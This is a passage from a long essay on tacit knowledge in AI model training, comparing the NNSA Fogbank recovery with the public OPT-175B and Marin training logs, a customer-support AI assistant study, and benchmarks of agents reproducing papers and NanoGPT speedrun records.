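The second lesson is that people can recover unrecognised knowledge by experiment, even when the original workers could not have helped them. NNSA says that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the original. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, so NNSA could not explode a warhead to check this and had to rely on evidence that the material met its design requirements.

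There is some dispute about how hard the recovery was, because people had used the Fogbank trouble to argue for designing new warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which wants eventual disarmament, argues in *Curating the Stockpile* that the Los Alamos article proves NNSA only had to give the restart some emphasis. That understates the difficulty, since NNSA gave it a great deal of emphasis under Code Blue and still missed the deadline. But the group is right that the agency solved the problem with the means it already had.

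### Where the comparison with AI training fails

NNSA could not rebuild its old plant as it was, because the safety rules had changed. An AI laboratory can copy software exactly, so if it has kept the code, configuration and data from a successful run, an agent can start the same run again, including the details nobody noticed. The laboratory's tools also log configurations and data versions automatically, so a change like the switch to modern cleaning would normally appear in the change history, whether or not the person who made it expected it to matter.

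This makes the search much easier. Suppose that a run from March worked, a run from September did not, and the team made 1,000 changes to the code in between. An agent can test the version halfway through the list to learn which half contains the harmful change, then repeat the process on that half. About ten tests are enough to find the change. But this works only if a single change caused the failure and a fairly short run reveals it. Two changes that are harmful only in combination are harder to find, and so is a change whose effect is small compared with the random variation between runs.

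The copy is also less exact than it looks, because a training run depends on things outside the laboratory's own files. The laboratory replaces its chips with newer ones. A new version of a software library maintained by other people may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors. Websites change or disappear, so a team that collects its data again gets different data. A team can store its old data and record its library versions, but it cannot keep old chips running for ever.

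The nearest equivalent to the purer Fogbank would be a better data filter. Suppose that an old filter failed to remove many leftover page menus from web text, and that the model learned from those menus how websites are organised. An engineer improves the filter, and everyone agrees that the data look cleaner, but some months later the model is worse at navigating websites. The records include the change and a sensible reason for it, but nobody is likely to suspect it until someone trains a model with the old filter and compares the two.

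Desmond took the Fogbank story as a warning for software. He argued that knowledge of a project's context starts to erode almost as soon as work stops, and that even a major investment in documentation "can't catch everything". He was thinking of old programs that nobody had worked on for years. In a laboratory that trains models continuously, less time passes between runs, and the people who changed the filter have probably not retired.

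A larger difference is that NNSA wanted the same material again, whereas a frontier laboratory rarely wants the same model. It makes the next one larger and changes the data and often the chips. Repeating the last run exactly gives the laboratory a working baseline, but each deliberate change may remove a condition that nobody knew the old result depended on. The agent then has to experiment, as the Fogbank team did. It can often recover a missing detail by running code, which is far cheaper than producing a trial batch in a chemical plant. Unlike NNSA, it can also test the finished product directly, though only for the abilities that someone thinks to measure.

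NNSA's staff learned something about quality from the pilot plant, but the bad batches still turned up in the full-size plant. In AI training, too, a fault can appear in a large run without having appeared in smaller ones.

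## What training teams write down: the public logs of OPT-175B and Marin

Unlike the new Fogbank team, which could read its predecessors' files, outsiders cannot read a frontier AI laboratory's internal records. The nearest evidence of what those records contain comes from the few teams that have published theirs. ML Engineering's *Publicly available training LLM/VLM logbooks* (2024) lists the known ones by year, starting with the BigScience project in 2021. Two projects are especially useful here. Meta published the logbook of a single large run that ended in January 2022, and Marin, a project at Stanford University, does most of its work in public. Neither project has trained a model that would count as frontier in 2026.

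### The OPT-175B logbook

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model that its researchers designed to match OpenAI's GPT-3. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta also released a 114-page logbook by the engineers who had kept the training going. In Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company says it wanted to help other researchers build on the work and to disclose how much computing power and human effort it had taken. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta open sources OPT-66B* reports that Meta released the logbooks of the smaller OPT models that June.

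*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarises a talk by Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT-175B paper. Five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do the training, for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruption, which left about two months for design and tuning. They spent the first month on roughly ten false starts, some wasted because of a bug in the training code. The eleventh run was the first attempt at full scale, and the team eventually abandoned it for a twelfth.

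*OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the model, counts 63 calendar days from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, whereas Zhang gives 56. The page does not explain the difference. The job was running for only 52 per cent of the time by the first count and 59 per cent by the second, partly because of hardware failures. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that these failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and estimate that there were another 70 or more automatic ones. At a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

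Their notes at these moments were terse. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, reproduces several entries, including "Node failure at ~1950 steps" and "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". A node is one machine in the cluster. An outsider can guess that 12 is the run number, but would need the rest of the log to decode the label. When the loss diverged, the engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the model. According to the course notes, they also wrote down the intent behind each experiment, which the curves in their monitoring software could not show. The paper refers readers to the logbook for the exact details of one early change, which were merely unpublished until Meta released the log.

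Other decisions appear without a reason. Zhang and colleagues write that they left out parts of a public text collection because those parts made training less stable "or were otherwise deemed unsuitable", and somebody presumably knew why they were unsuitable. The team also stored the model's weights in FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, and Zhang told her audience that not using the alternative, bfloat16, had been an oversight. The paper links the diverging losses to a scaling factor that the team used to cope with FP16's limits. The engineers may therefore have spent weeks treating the effects of a choice that nobody had consciously made, and even a perfect log could not have recorded a reason for that choice.

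### How an experiment passes through Marin's records

Marin calls itself an open lab. Kilaru and Hall (2025) say in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* that it aims to share the whole process behind a model, including the code, data, experiments, settings and training logs.

A Marin experiment has a GitHub issue, a numbered public thread where the team describes its plan and people comment. The code is usually named after the issue, so anyone who finds the file for experiment 1395 can look up issue 1395. The team records measurements in an online experiment tracker, where it also writes short illustrated reports. When an experiment ends, the team adds its conclusion to an index, Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, with links to the issue and the tracker. Other issues stay open. Marin lists several proposals for training data classifiers among them, and readers can't tell from the list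 whether the team lacked time or lost confidence in the idea.

The links between Marin's records are sometimes wrong. The final stage of its largest 2025 run has issue number 1581, but the code for that stage is labeled 1529, the number of an earlier attempt that the team abandoned. The team's own account gives the number as 1681 in one place. A colleague would sort this out in seconds, and an agent could too if it checked what the threads were about instead of trusting the numbers.

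A decision and the reason for it can also be recorded in different places. The team ran one experiment to decide whether Marin should use z-loss, a small penalty on the model's raw output scores, by default. The verdict in the index is that it "seems not harmful", so the team would use it. The retrospective on Marin's 8-billion-parameter model gives the main reason, which is that the model's last layer had grown out of control late in training until the team added the penalty. An agent that read only the index would know to use z-loss but not why, and might drop it to save a little computation.

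Marin has since also begun to publish its expectations. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model, and that the finished model had a lower loss. Announcing the prediction first prevents the team from later revising its memory of what it expected, but doesn't show who on the team had doubted the figure, or why.

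### What Marin's retrospectives say about failed runs

Marin published long retrospectives on its 8-billion-parameter (8B) and 32-billion-parameter (32B) models. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) mentions that on most days just one person kept the 32B run going.

According to the 8B retrospective, the team had not planned the run's five phases in advance and adapted as its deadlines and data supply changed. Partway through, the team discovered that it was still using a setting from an older model, which the writer mentions "to my continued embarrassment". It attributed a brief spike in the loss to correcting this setting but did not investigate. The team warns that the retrospective may contain minor inaccuracies because they wrote it after the run.

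For the 32B model, the team scaled up the recipe that had worked before, but the loss spiked much more often. Three successive safeguards failed to stop the spikes, which became unmanageable after 80,000 steps. Two attempts to rescue the run without changing the model's design also failed. The team then added QK-Norm, which keeps certain values inside the model from growing too large, and the spikes disappeared. Other groups had already reported that QK-Norm helped large models. Marin's team had considered it at the outset but left it out because the 8B model and a 70B trial had been stable without it. In a retrospective that explains this choice more openly than most training records explain a rejected option, the team admits to "some hubris".

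A separate report in the experiment tracker explains why the Marin team felt reassured while the spikes were getting worse. The 32B model was well ahead of the 8B model for the same amount of computation, although the report notes that the two had used different data. The retrospective's account of this phase omits that comparison and concludes that safeguards could not replace a change of design. That conclusion is useful, but an agent deciding whether to worry about the next spikes would also benefit from knowing the argument that wrongly reassured the team.

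The last stage also failed once. After 32,000 steps and about a trillion tokens (pieces of text), the model scored 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a standard set of school mathematics problems. The training data included the test questions in a different format, which made the model worse at the usual format. The team had already changed its code to leave out the file with the questions, but the cluster still held a copy of the data from before the change. Anyone who checked the current code or its change history would have concluded that the model had never seen the questions, so an agent would have had to inspect the stored files to discover that it had.

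The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the stage with cleaner data. The retrospective makes clear that the team's total of 6.4 trillion training tokens for the finished model excludes the failed attempt.

### Ten entries, sorted

The table sorts ten entries into the four kinds of know-how. A detail counts as unrecognised if it affected the results before anyone noticed it. The two OPT entries come from quotations in the course notes.

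| Entry | Source | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machines cost "$2500/hour" | OPT logbook | Recorded | The cost is the reason for the rule against leaving them idle |
| Batch size falls from 8,192 to 7,680 "for divisibility by 3" | Marin, 32B | Recorded | The team had gone from four groups of chips to three |
| Z-loss "seems not harmful" | Marin, index | Recorded | The verdict links to the experiment |
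| "We need to swap out 68" | OPT logbook | Sayable but unrecorded | The writer could have said what was wrong with machine 68 |
| A safeguard follows "a tip from Luca Soldaini" | Marin, 32B | Sayable but unrecorded | He could presumably explain why he expected it to help |
| Data with test questions had "already been cached" | Marin, 32B | Unrecognised | Nobody knew that the model was training on them |
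| A "somewhat unlucky shuffle" of the data | Marin, 32B | Unrecognised | Nobody suspected the order of the data until late in the run |
| Some test texts end in "a space character" | Marin, 8B | Unrecognised | The extra space had made the model look worse on those texts |
| Spikes mean "we were doomed", or look acceptable | Marin, 32B | Strictly tacit | Outsiders judged the same run differently |
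| Data proportions set "more or less arbitrarily" | Marin, 8B | Strictly tacit | Somebody chose by feel, if know-how came into it at all |

Of the ten items in the table, three are recorded, two are sayable but unrecorded, three are unrecognised and two are strictly tacit. These counts don't measure how common each kind is, because the selection favours variety. Ten consecutive entries in the OPT logbook might all be about broken machines. The table also can't include details that Marin's team has yet to notice, because unrecognised knowledge enters a log only after somebody recognises it. The three unrecognised items in the table have since been logged, so an agent starting today could read about them.

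Some of the labels are debatable. The people who thought the run was doomed may have had reasons they could have given if asked, in which case their knowledge was sayable. The data proportions might reflect years of experience or a quick guess. The wording is consistent with either, and even the person who chose the proportions might not know which it was.

### What the logs leave out

Both projects recorded settings, times, errors and results well. Marin's readers can find the exact step at which the batch size changed.

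The teams recorded their reasons less consistently. According to Teague, the OPT team had no formal process for its experiments and settled most questions by debate. The conclusion of a debate usually goes into the log, perhaps with the winning argument. Rejected options are harder to find, because nobody ran them and so they have no training curves. Doubts are also hard to find. An engineer who is 60 per cent sure of a change enters the same value in the configuration file as one who is certain, and once the change has worked or failed, the doubt seems too foolish or too obvious to mention.

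The logs contain almost nothing about who was trusted and why. During the 32B spikes, Marin heard from some people who predicted disaster, some who hedged and some who saw no problem. The retrospective includes none of their names, but it does include Soldaini's and mentions that the safeguard he suggested already existed in another open model, OLMo. Readers still have to work out why the team acted on his advice and not on the predictions of disaster. Collins had the same difficulty with the physicists' email. If the original comments survive under people's names, an agent could check who expected the breakdown at step 80,000, though one run is too little to establish anyone's reputation.

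### How know-how passes between members

A team needs some other way to pass on what the logs leave out. Nathan Lambert, who helped train the Tülu 3 models at the research institute Ai2, discusses this in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. He draws on his own experience and on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier laboratories. He recommends keeping the core team small and, where possible, in one room, and thinks remote work can do harm while best practice is changing so fast. He also warns against information silos, but thinks they are partly inevitable because the best employees hold "so much know how".

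He places the skill of managing "yolo runs", in which a team goes ahead with decisions that its experiments do not support, furthest from any document. Laboratories covet people who can do this well, and he says the skill stays close to the models. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, gives the opposite advice, which is never to change anything without first testing that it helps. But it also calls training a learning-by-doing discipline, in which a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Some of that improvement ends up in code and notes, and some must stay with the people, but neither source tries to separate the two.

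Lambert's figures for Tülu 3 give a rough idea of how much work documentation can save. The project ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024, had more than 20 authors and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. He thinks two to four focused engineers could now apply the same approach. He also estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating extensively documented work. These are one practitioner's estimates. The saving comes partly from skipping dead ends, and the engineers would also bring their own know-how. Even so, a written recipe for this kind of work, unlike the articles on TEA lasers, seems to contain most of what a competent team needs to repeat it.

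Lambert adds that working continuously through the year would have shortened the project by about a month, because starting up takes a long time. An archive might help an agent avoid part of this delay, because the agent can reread everything on the first morning. It would not help with tasks such as finding people and computers, which Lambert's figure may include.

### Writing for outsiders

The Smol Training Playbook describes how Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. It says research reports "only show what worked" and make every decision look obvious in hindsight, so it includes failures, such as a restart after a trillion tokens and a subtle bug in the code that divides the model among chips.

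They also add much that a log for colleagues would leave out, because colleagues would already know most of it. They explain, for example, that scientific papers are full of knowledge but can be poor training material for a small model because their style is too narrow and specialised. They advise asking, before testing any change, whether it will help the intended use and whether it will improve the training itself. These explanations give an outsider much of the "codebook" that Duguid thought a message needs.

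The drawback is that the writers choose what to include. They say they tried to tell "an organized story" rather than list everything they did. An agent looking for an unrecognised cause may need the events that such a story leaves out as irrelevant. Marin's retrospectives also tell a story, but they link to the threads and measurements behind it.

A public log may also be more guarded than a private one. The OPT-175B logbook refers to the team's computing supplier only as "cloud" or "CSP", while the logbooks of the smaller models use "azure" in the names of the same tools. *OPT-175B* points out that this and other terms identify the supplier as Microsoft Azure. Most likely, somebody edited the OPT-175B log before its release. The change conceals very little, but readers can't assume they have the engineers' exact words, since the editor might also have removed other things, such as blunt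 remarks about colleagues.

Publication can also make a record fuller. Marin's team knows that strangers will read its threads, so it has a reason to explain plans that a private team might agree on without explanation. Outsiders add comments too. The team has admitted to hubris and embarrassment, which suggests that an audience doesn't necessarily make people defensive, at least in a project that set out to be open.

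A frontier laboratory's private archive probably contains far more material than either public log, including chat messages and code reviews in which people are less careful about what they say. But its staff probably write down their reasons less often, because teams that publish their logs are unusual and likely to be better than average at doing so. Marin's records are therefore a poor guide to how often a company's records include reasons. An agent using a company's archive would more often have to piece the reason together from a configuration change, the run that preceded it and an unfinished conversation.

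## Call-centre transcripts: learning from records what skilled workers did not state

An unstated reason is easier to work out when the records contain many similar cases to compare. If the records show thousands of people dealing with the same sort of problem, and how each attempt ended, a model can learn what skilled people do even though none of them has explained it. The best-measured example comes from customer support, where Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 workers at a large American software company while it introduced an AI assistant.

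### An assistant trained on other people's chats

The company sells software to small businesses, and its customers often need help with payroll, taxes or access to their accounts. The support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered by text chat. A chat took about 40 minutes, and the workers spent much of that time finding out what was wrong.

An outside supplier built the assistant on a version of OpenAI's GPT. It trained the model further on past chats labelled with whether the worker had solved the problem, how long the chat took and whether the company considered the worker a top performer. It also trained the model to prefer replies that showed empathy and offered suitable technical documents. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and sometimes linked to the company's internal documentation. Workers could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. When the assistant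 had too little training data for a situation, it suggested nothing.

Workers needed a three-hour training session before they could use it, and the supplier had only two people to run the sessions. Managers also avoided sending a whole team at once, so colleagues doing the same job started at different times. In October 2020 about 5 per cent of a typical team had the assistant, and by January 2021 about 70 per cent did. The economists used these differences to estimate its effect with the equation

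yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of problems worker i solved per hour in month t. The term α accounts for some workers being better than others, δ for some months being harder, and X for the worker's experience, while ε is the unexplained remainder. AI equals 1 once the worker has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the assistant's estimated effect. Managers chose who started first, which makes this weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A small pilot assigned workers at random and gave similar results, but only 22 of the workers in the analysis had the assistant, and the economists could not identify the original control group.

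With the assistant, workers solved on average 0.30 more problems per hour, a gain of about 15 per cent on a base of 1.97. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36 per cent. Workers in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year's experience did not measurably improve. Newcomers who had used the assistant for two months did as well as colleagues who had worked for more than six months without it. The most skilled workers solved no more problems per hour than before, and their solution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. An earlier version of the study, a 2023 working paper, gave an average gain of 14 per cent and a gain of 34 per cent for novices.

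One would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the methods of the best workers, who had little to gain from seeing them. But a good manual would also help novices most, so the economists looked at how the workers wrote and at what happened when the assistant stopped working.

### What novices picked up

To compare how workers wrote, the economists converted the text of their chats into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then scored the similarity of these lists from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in meaning). The average similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled workers' chats was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. A single worker's chats from different months scored 0.67, because customers and their problems vary. That makes 0.67 a realistic maximum, and the assistant closed about half of the gap to it. The low-skilled workers changed their writing more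 than the high-skilled ones did.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because a change in the customers' questions would also change the text. Workers who paste in the same suggestions will sound alike even if they have learned nothing.

The outages are better evidence of learning. The assistant occasionally failed for minutes or hours, leaving workers to manage without it. During these outages, workers who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. These estimates are imprecise, and the outages did not happen at random. The economists could also measure only how long the chats took, not whether the workers solved the problems. Still,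 some know-how seems to have passed from skilled workers to novices through a model, without the personal contact that the builders of TEA lasers had needed.

### How a model learns from traces

Suppose several thousand customers begin a chat by saying they cannot log in. Some workers immediately tell the customer to reset the password. Others first ask which software version the customer has and what appears on the screen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that top performers often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but avoids wasting time on the wrong problem.

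The outcome labels connect these habits to results. If chats with early questions end in a solution more often, training makes the model more likely to suggest such questions early in similar chats. Nobody has to state the rule that early questions help, and the workers who ask them need not know that the questions make them better at their job. Records can therefore contain know-how that is tacit in Polanyi's sense.

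The method needs many comparable cases, a clear outcome for each, and workers who handled them differently. The comparison between workers must also be fair. The company assigned each chat to whichever worker was free, so the best workers' results were not due to easier customers. If it had sent the hardest problems to its best workers, more of their chats would have ended badly, and a model could have learned to avoid their habits.

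In *Automation's appetite for human traces*, an essay on how companies collect such data, Oderinwale adds that the recording needs enough context to make sense of an action, but not every keystroke. The model must also infer the intention behind the action, and experts' explanations are an incomplete guide to that. A support chat is unusually favourable in this respect because the worker and the customer communicate only by typing, whereas colleagues in an AI laboratory also talk.

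### Did it learn phrases or judgement?

The assistant may have learned to sound like a good support worker without learning a good worker's diagnostic skill. One of its suggestions, "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", involves no diagnosis. After workers received the assistant, customers became politer and asked for a manager almost 25 per cent less often. The workers' English also became more idiomatic, especially in the Philippines. GPT could already write fluent, friendly English before it had seen any of the company's chats. Since the study does not compare the assistant with an ordinary GPT model, it cannot show how much of the gain came from the company's records. Some of the gain may also have come from the links to internal documents, where the knowledge was already written down.

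The assistant's suggested phrases do not easily explain why it helped more with some problems than with others. Chats became about 10 per cent shorter for the most common topics, 14 per cent shorter for moderately rare ones and 11 per cent shorter for the rarest, where the assistant had few examples to learn from. It also helped workers more with topics they had seldom encountered themselves. Friendly wording should be about equally useful for any problem, so the assistant probably conveyed something about the problems themselves, although the linked documents may account for part of this. Ready-made text also cannot explain why chats were faster during outages of the assistant, when workers had to type everything themselves.

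A randomised experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba gives the sceptic more support. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Workers with access to it finished faster and received better ratings, but customers returned with the same problem within three days about as often as before. These chats were short and mostly followed standard procedures, which left less room for better diagnosis than a 40-minute technical support session. Among the top fifth of workers, those with the assistant received lower ratings and more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once, since these workers used its suggestions less than others did.

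Neither study tested an assistant working alone. At the software company, workers adopted only 38 per cent of the suggestions, so they still had to judge which ones suited the customer. The assistant seems to have learned some useful know-how about particular problems as well as phrases, but there is no evidence that it could have replaced the best workers' judgement, and it did not make those workers better. An AI laboratory would need more than a system that brings everyone up to the level of its best engineers if it wanted its next model to surpass the last.

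### Small experiments and large runs

Some of the work in an AI laboratory meets the conditions for learning from traces much better than the rest.

| Condition | Support chats | Small training experiments | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable cases | 3 million in the study | Hundreds or thousands per project | A few |
| Time until the outcome | About 40 minutes | Minutes to days | Weeks or months |
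| Outcome | Problem solved or not | Usually one score | Many scores, some of which disagree |
| Differences between cases | Customer, problem and worker | Often one or two settings | Size, data, code and chips together |

Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, applied the method to small training runs. Researchers commonly predict a run's final loss with a formula known as the Chinchilla law:

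loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants fitted to earlier runs. The formula gives the same answer for every run of a given size, regardless of its settings. The researchers therefore trained a small language model on more than 3,000 public logs, from Marin and a project called StepLaw, to predict how far each run would depart from the formula. The model's inputs included the learning rate, the warm-up and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

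The model's predictions had 20 to 40 per cent less error than the formula's, and they remained useful for runs with up to ten times the computing power of any in its training data. It also picked up a rarely noticed interaction between the optimizer and weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. So a model can extract unrecognised knowledge from logs in which nobody has stated it. To do this, the model needed logs of badly tuned runs as well as good ones.

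However, the researchers removed runs that were unstable or had stopped early, so the model could not learn which settings make a run fail. The largest runs in the data trained models with about 1.2 billion parameters, a small fraction of OPT-175B's. The researchers also doubt that the model could make predictions for a new architecture or dataset without more logs, and frontier laboratories regularly change both.

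Choosing which idea to try first is closer to what people mean by research judgement. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from past papers, labelled only with which idea had worked better. Using a program that searched earlier papers, the trained model picked the better idea in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, it was right about half the time. Training it on explanations it had written itself did not help. On 45 pairs about language models, the system scored 64.4 per cent, while the majority vote of five specialists scored 48.9 per cent. That is a small sample, but the system also scored 63.6 per cent on unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1 per cent on a similar task with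 a much smaller model. A laboratory's own tracker might be better training material than papers, because it includes the ideas that people abandoned.

A quick, clear score also matters when an AI system runs new experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), models designed experiments for a separate coding agent to run on a single chip, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. The best model matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing time. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method from two other models. Those models' efficiency relative to the experts fell by roughly half, although four tasks were too few to rule out chance. *TasteVal* tests re-deriving knowledge more than learning it from old records, but both depend on knowing which attempts worked.

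Comparing outcomes becomes unreliable with large training runs. If a laboratory has completed five runs and changed fifty things between them, it cannot tell from the outcomes which changes helped. Engineers also lower the learning rate when a run is already in trouble, so low learning rates will often appear in the logs of bad runs. A model trained only on this pattern might predict that lowering the rate makes runs worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that where products change quickly, an assistant trained on old records may recommend outdated practice. The support workers' products were fairly stable, but a training recipe may be out of date within a year.

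But a long run also involves many smaller decisions. Each time the loss jumps or a machine behaves oddly, somebody chooses what to do, and the logs often show within hours whether it worked. The OPT-175B run alone required dozens of these decisions. An agent with several years of such logs could probably learn when to go back to a checkpoint and which machines to remove. It would have far fewer examples of how to design the next large model.

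## Experiments that give agents more and more of the record

The call-centre study could not separate what the assistant had learned from the company's chats from what GPT already knew. An experimenter can measure the value of a record more directly by giving an agent the same task several times, each time with more information. Researchers have done this with several kinds of programming task, most of them from machine learning, using published papers, hints or source code. No agent had a laboratory's chat archive or experiment tracker, so the results apply to internal records only by analogy.

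### Rebuilding a method from its paper

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tested how well agents can write working code for a machine-learning method when given the paper that describes it but not its authors' code. They sorted the information an agent might have into four levels, each including the one before.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| R0 | The paper itself |
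| R1 | The papers it cites, with their code |
| R2 | Execution feedback from attempts to reproduce the paper |
| R3 | Papers, code and execution feedback from a wider group of similar work |

Let Φ be the set of decisions that someone must make to reproduce the method, such as how to scale the input data. Let R ⊢ φ mean that the agent can settle decision φ correctly with the information in R. Li and colleagues define the paper's tacit knowledge as

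K = {φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}

These are the decisions that the agent cannot settle from the paper alone but can settle with everything in R3. Li and colleagues label them with Collins's three terms, calling a decision relational if the agent can first settle it at R1, somatic if at R2, and collective if at R3.

Their system, PaperRepro, has a method for each level.

1. A language model ranks the cited papers by how useful their code is likely to be, and the system keeps only the best few.
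2. The agent compares the target paper with each of these and sorts the parts of the program into those it can reuse, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch.
3. It runs the program, reads the errors and results, and revises the code.
4. It consults notes from earlier practice. Before the test, it reproduced 191 other papers in groups of similar work, and kept the tricks that recurred in at least half of a group and improved its results on a separate set of 30 papers.

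The test used 40 papers from 2025 onwards, covering ten tasks in recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. PaperRepro and its five rivals all ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The score was the performance gap between the official code's results, P, and those of the agent's code, P̂:

gap = (1/n) Σ |Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ| / max(Pᵢ, P̂ᵢ) × 100%

If the official code scores 0.80 and the agent's code scores 0.72, the gap is 10 per cent. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 per cent, compared with 34.72 per cent for the next-best method, which also takes code from cited papers. PaperRepro's gap was smallest in long-term forecasting, at 3.27 per cent, and largest in anomaly detection, at 25.44 per cent.

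Li and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time and measured the gap again.

| Part removed | Gap, recommendation systems (%) | Gap, time series (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.77 | 9.94 |
| Analysis of neighbouring papers | 21.77 | 25.44 |
| Notes from practice on other papers | 36.88 | 38.66 |
| Filter that selects relevant papers | 44.33 | 47.66 |
| Execution feedback | 49.55 | 52.33 |

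### Why the table flatters execution feedback

The last row may overstate how much of a paper's tacit knowledge agents recover by running code, because the scoring rule counts a program that does not run as zero, which makes its gap 100 per cent. Suppose that, without feedback, 43 per cent of the recommendation programs crashed and the rest came as close to the official results as the full system does. The average gap would be 0.43 × 100 + 0.57 × 10.77, or about 49 per cent, almost exactly the figure in the table. A program that nobody has run often contains a small mistake, such as an array of the wrong shape, and few people would call the ability to fix it tacit knowledge. The table gives only averages, so it does not show how much of the loss came from crashes and how much from subtler errors.

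The agent is also given the result it must reach. After each attempt it compares its score with the one in the paper, and it keeps revising until the two are close or it runs out of attempts. It could therefore match the score by making a wrong decision about the data and offsetting it with a wrong learning rate. Experts who read the code gave PaperRepro an average of 8.49 out of 10 for fidelity and completeness, against 6.23 for the best rival, so it was probably not just matching numbers. But an AI laboratory has a known result to aim for only when it repeats an old run. For a new run it has at best a prediction, like the loss that Marin's team announced in advance.

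The definition of tacit knowledge is also a problem, because it includes only decisions that the agent can settle at R3. Everything it counts as tacit is therefore recoverable by construction. Anything that no amount of code and feedback would reveal, including whatever is strictly tacit, falls outside K. Such decisions may account for part of the remaining 10 per cent gap, but the experiment can't identify them. The definition also depends on the agent, since a model that learned more of a field's conventions in pretraining can settle more decisions from the paper alone, which leaves fewer to count as tacit.

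Collins's labels have also changed meaning. Somatic knowledge, which for him concerned the body, is now know-how that the agent re-derives from logs and error messages. The "collective" notes started with engineering rules, such as keeping all the data on the same device, and moved on to training tricks and advice about simpler designs. A language model wrote these notes, and they improved the results of four other models. Collins doubted that anyone could spell out collective knowledge, so by his standards most of the notes would be relational, meaning that researchers in the field could have stated them but had no reason to.

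All four levels consist of material that an outsider can obtain, so PaperRepro is in the position of a rival company that starts from publications. An agent inside the original laboratory could read most of the decisions in Φ in the official code. The experiment gives only indirect evidence about such an agent. If an outsider's agent can get within 10 per cent by reading related code and running its own, then most of what these papers omit could be written down or found by experiment. However, the papers describe fairly small models, and many closely related models exist. In two of the three fields, more than 70 per cent of the agent's first draft was code reused or adapted from other papers.

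### Hints for a faster training script

A cleaner experiment varies the information and holds everything else constant, including the agent's ability to run code. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, using records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to less than 3 minutes in May 2025. Each record comes with its full script, so an experimenter can give an agent one record's script and ask it to match the speed of the next.

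Zhao and colleagues built 19 such tasks. Some agents received only the old script. Others also received one or more hints about the next record: pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a description in prose, or a short imitation of a research paper. The score is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovered:

FSRᵢ = (tᵢ − t′ᵢ₊₁) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁)

Here tᵢ is the old record's training time, tᵢ₊₁ is the new record's, and t′ᵢ₊₁ is the agent's. If the old record took ten minutes, the new one eight, and the agent's script nine, the agent recovered half of the speed-up.

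The researchers tested four models with five methods of searching for a solution. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average across the five methods, as a percentage of the human speed-up.

| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 20 | Under 20 | Under 20 | Under 20 |
| Pseudocode | 40–43 | 7–20 | 13–23 | 5–18 |
| Prose | 16–26 | 6–10 | 9–19 | 3–14 |
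| Imitation paper | 12–25 | 9–20 | 15–24 | 6–34 |
| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38 | 20–28 | 12–24 | 9–30 |
| All three | 24–46 | 24–41 | 14–26 | 10–31 |

Information clearly helped the best agents. OpenAI's o3-mini went from recovering less than 20 per cent of the speed-up to more than 40 per cent. But even agents that had been told what to change recovered less than half of it, because they had difficulty turning a correct description into working code. Pseudocode alone helped o3-mini far more than a hint resembling a publication, which is a good sign for agents that can read a laboratory's code and change history.

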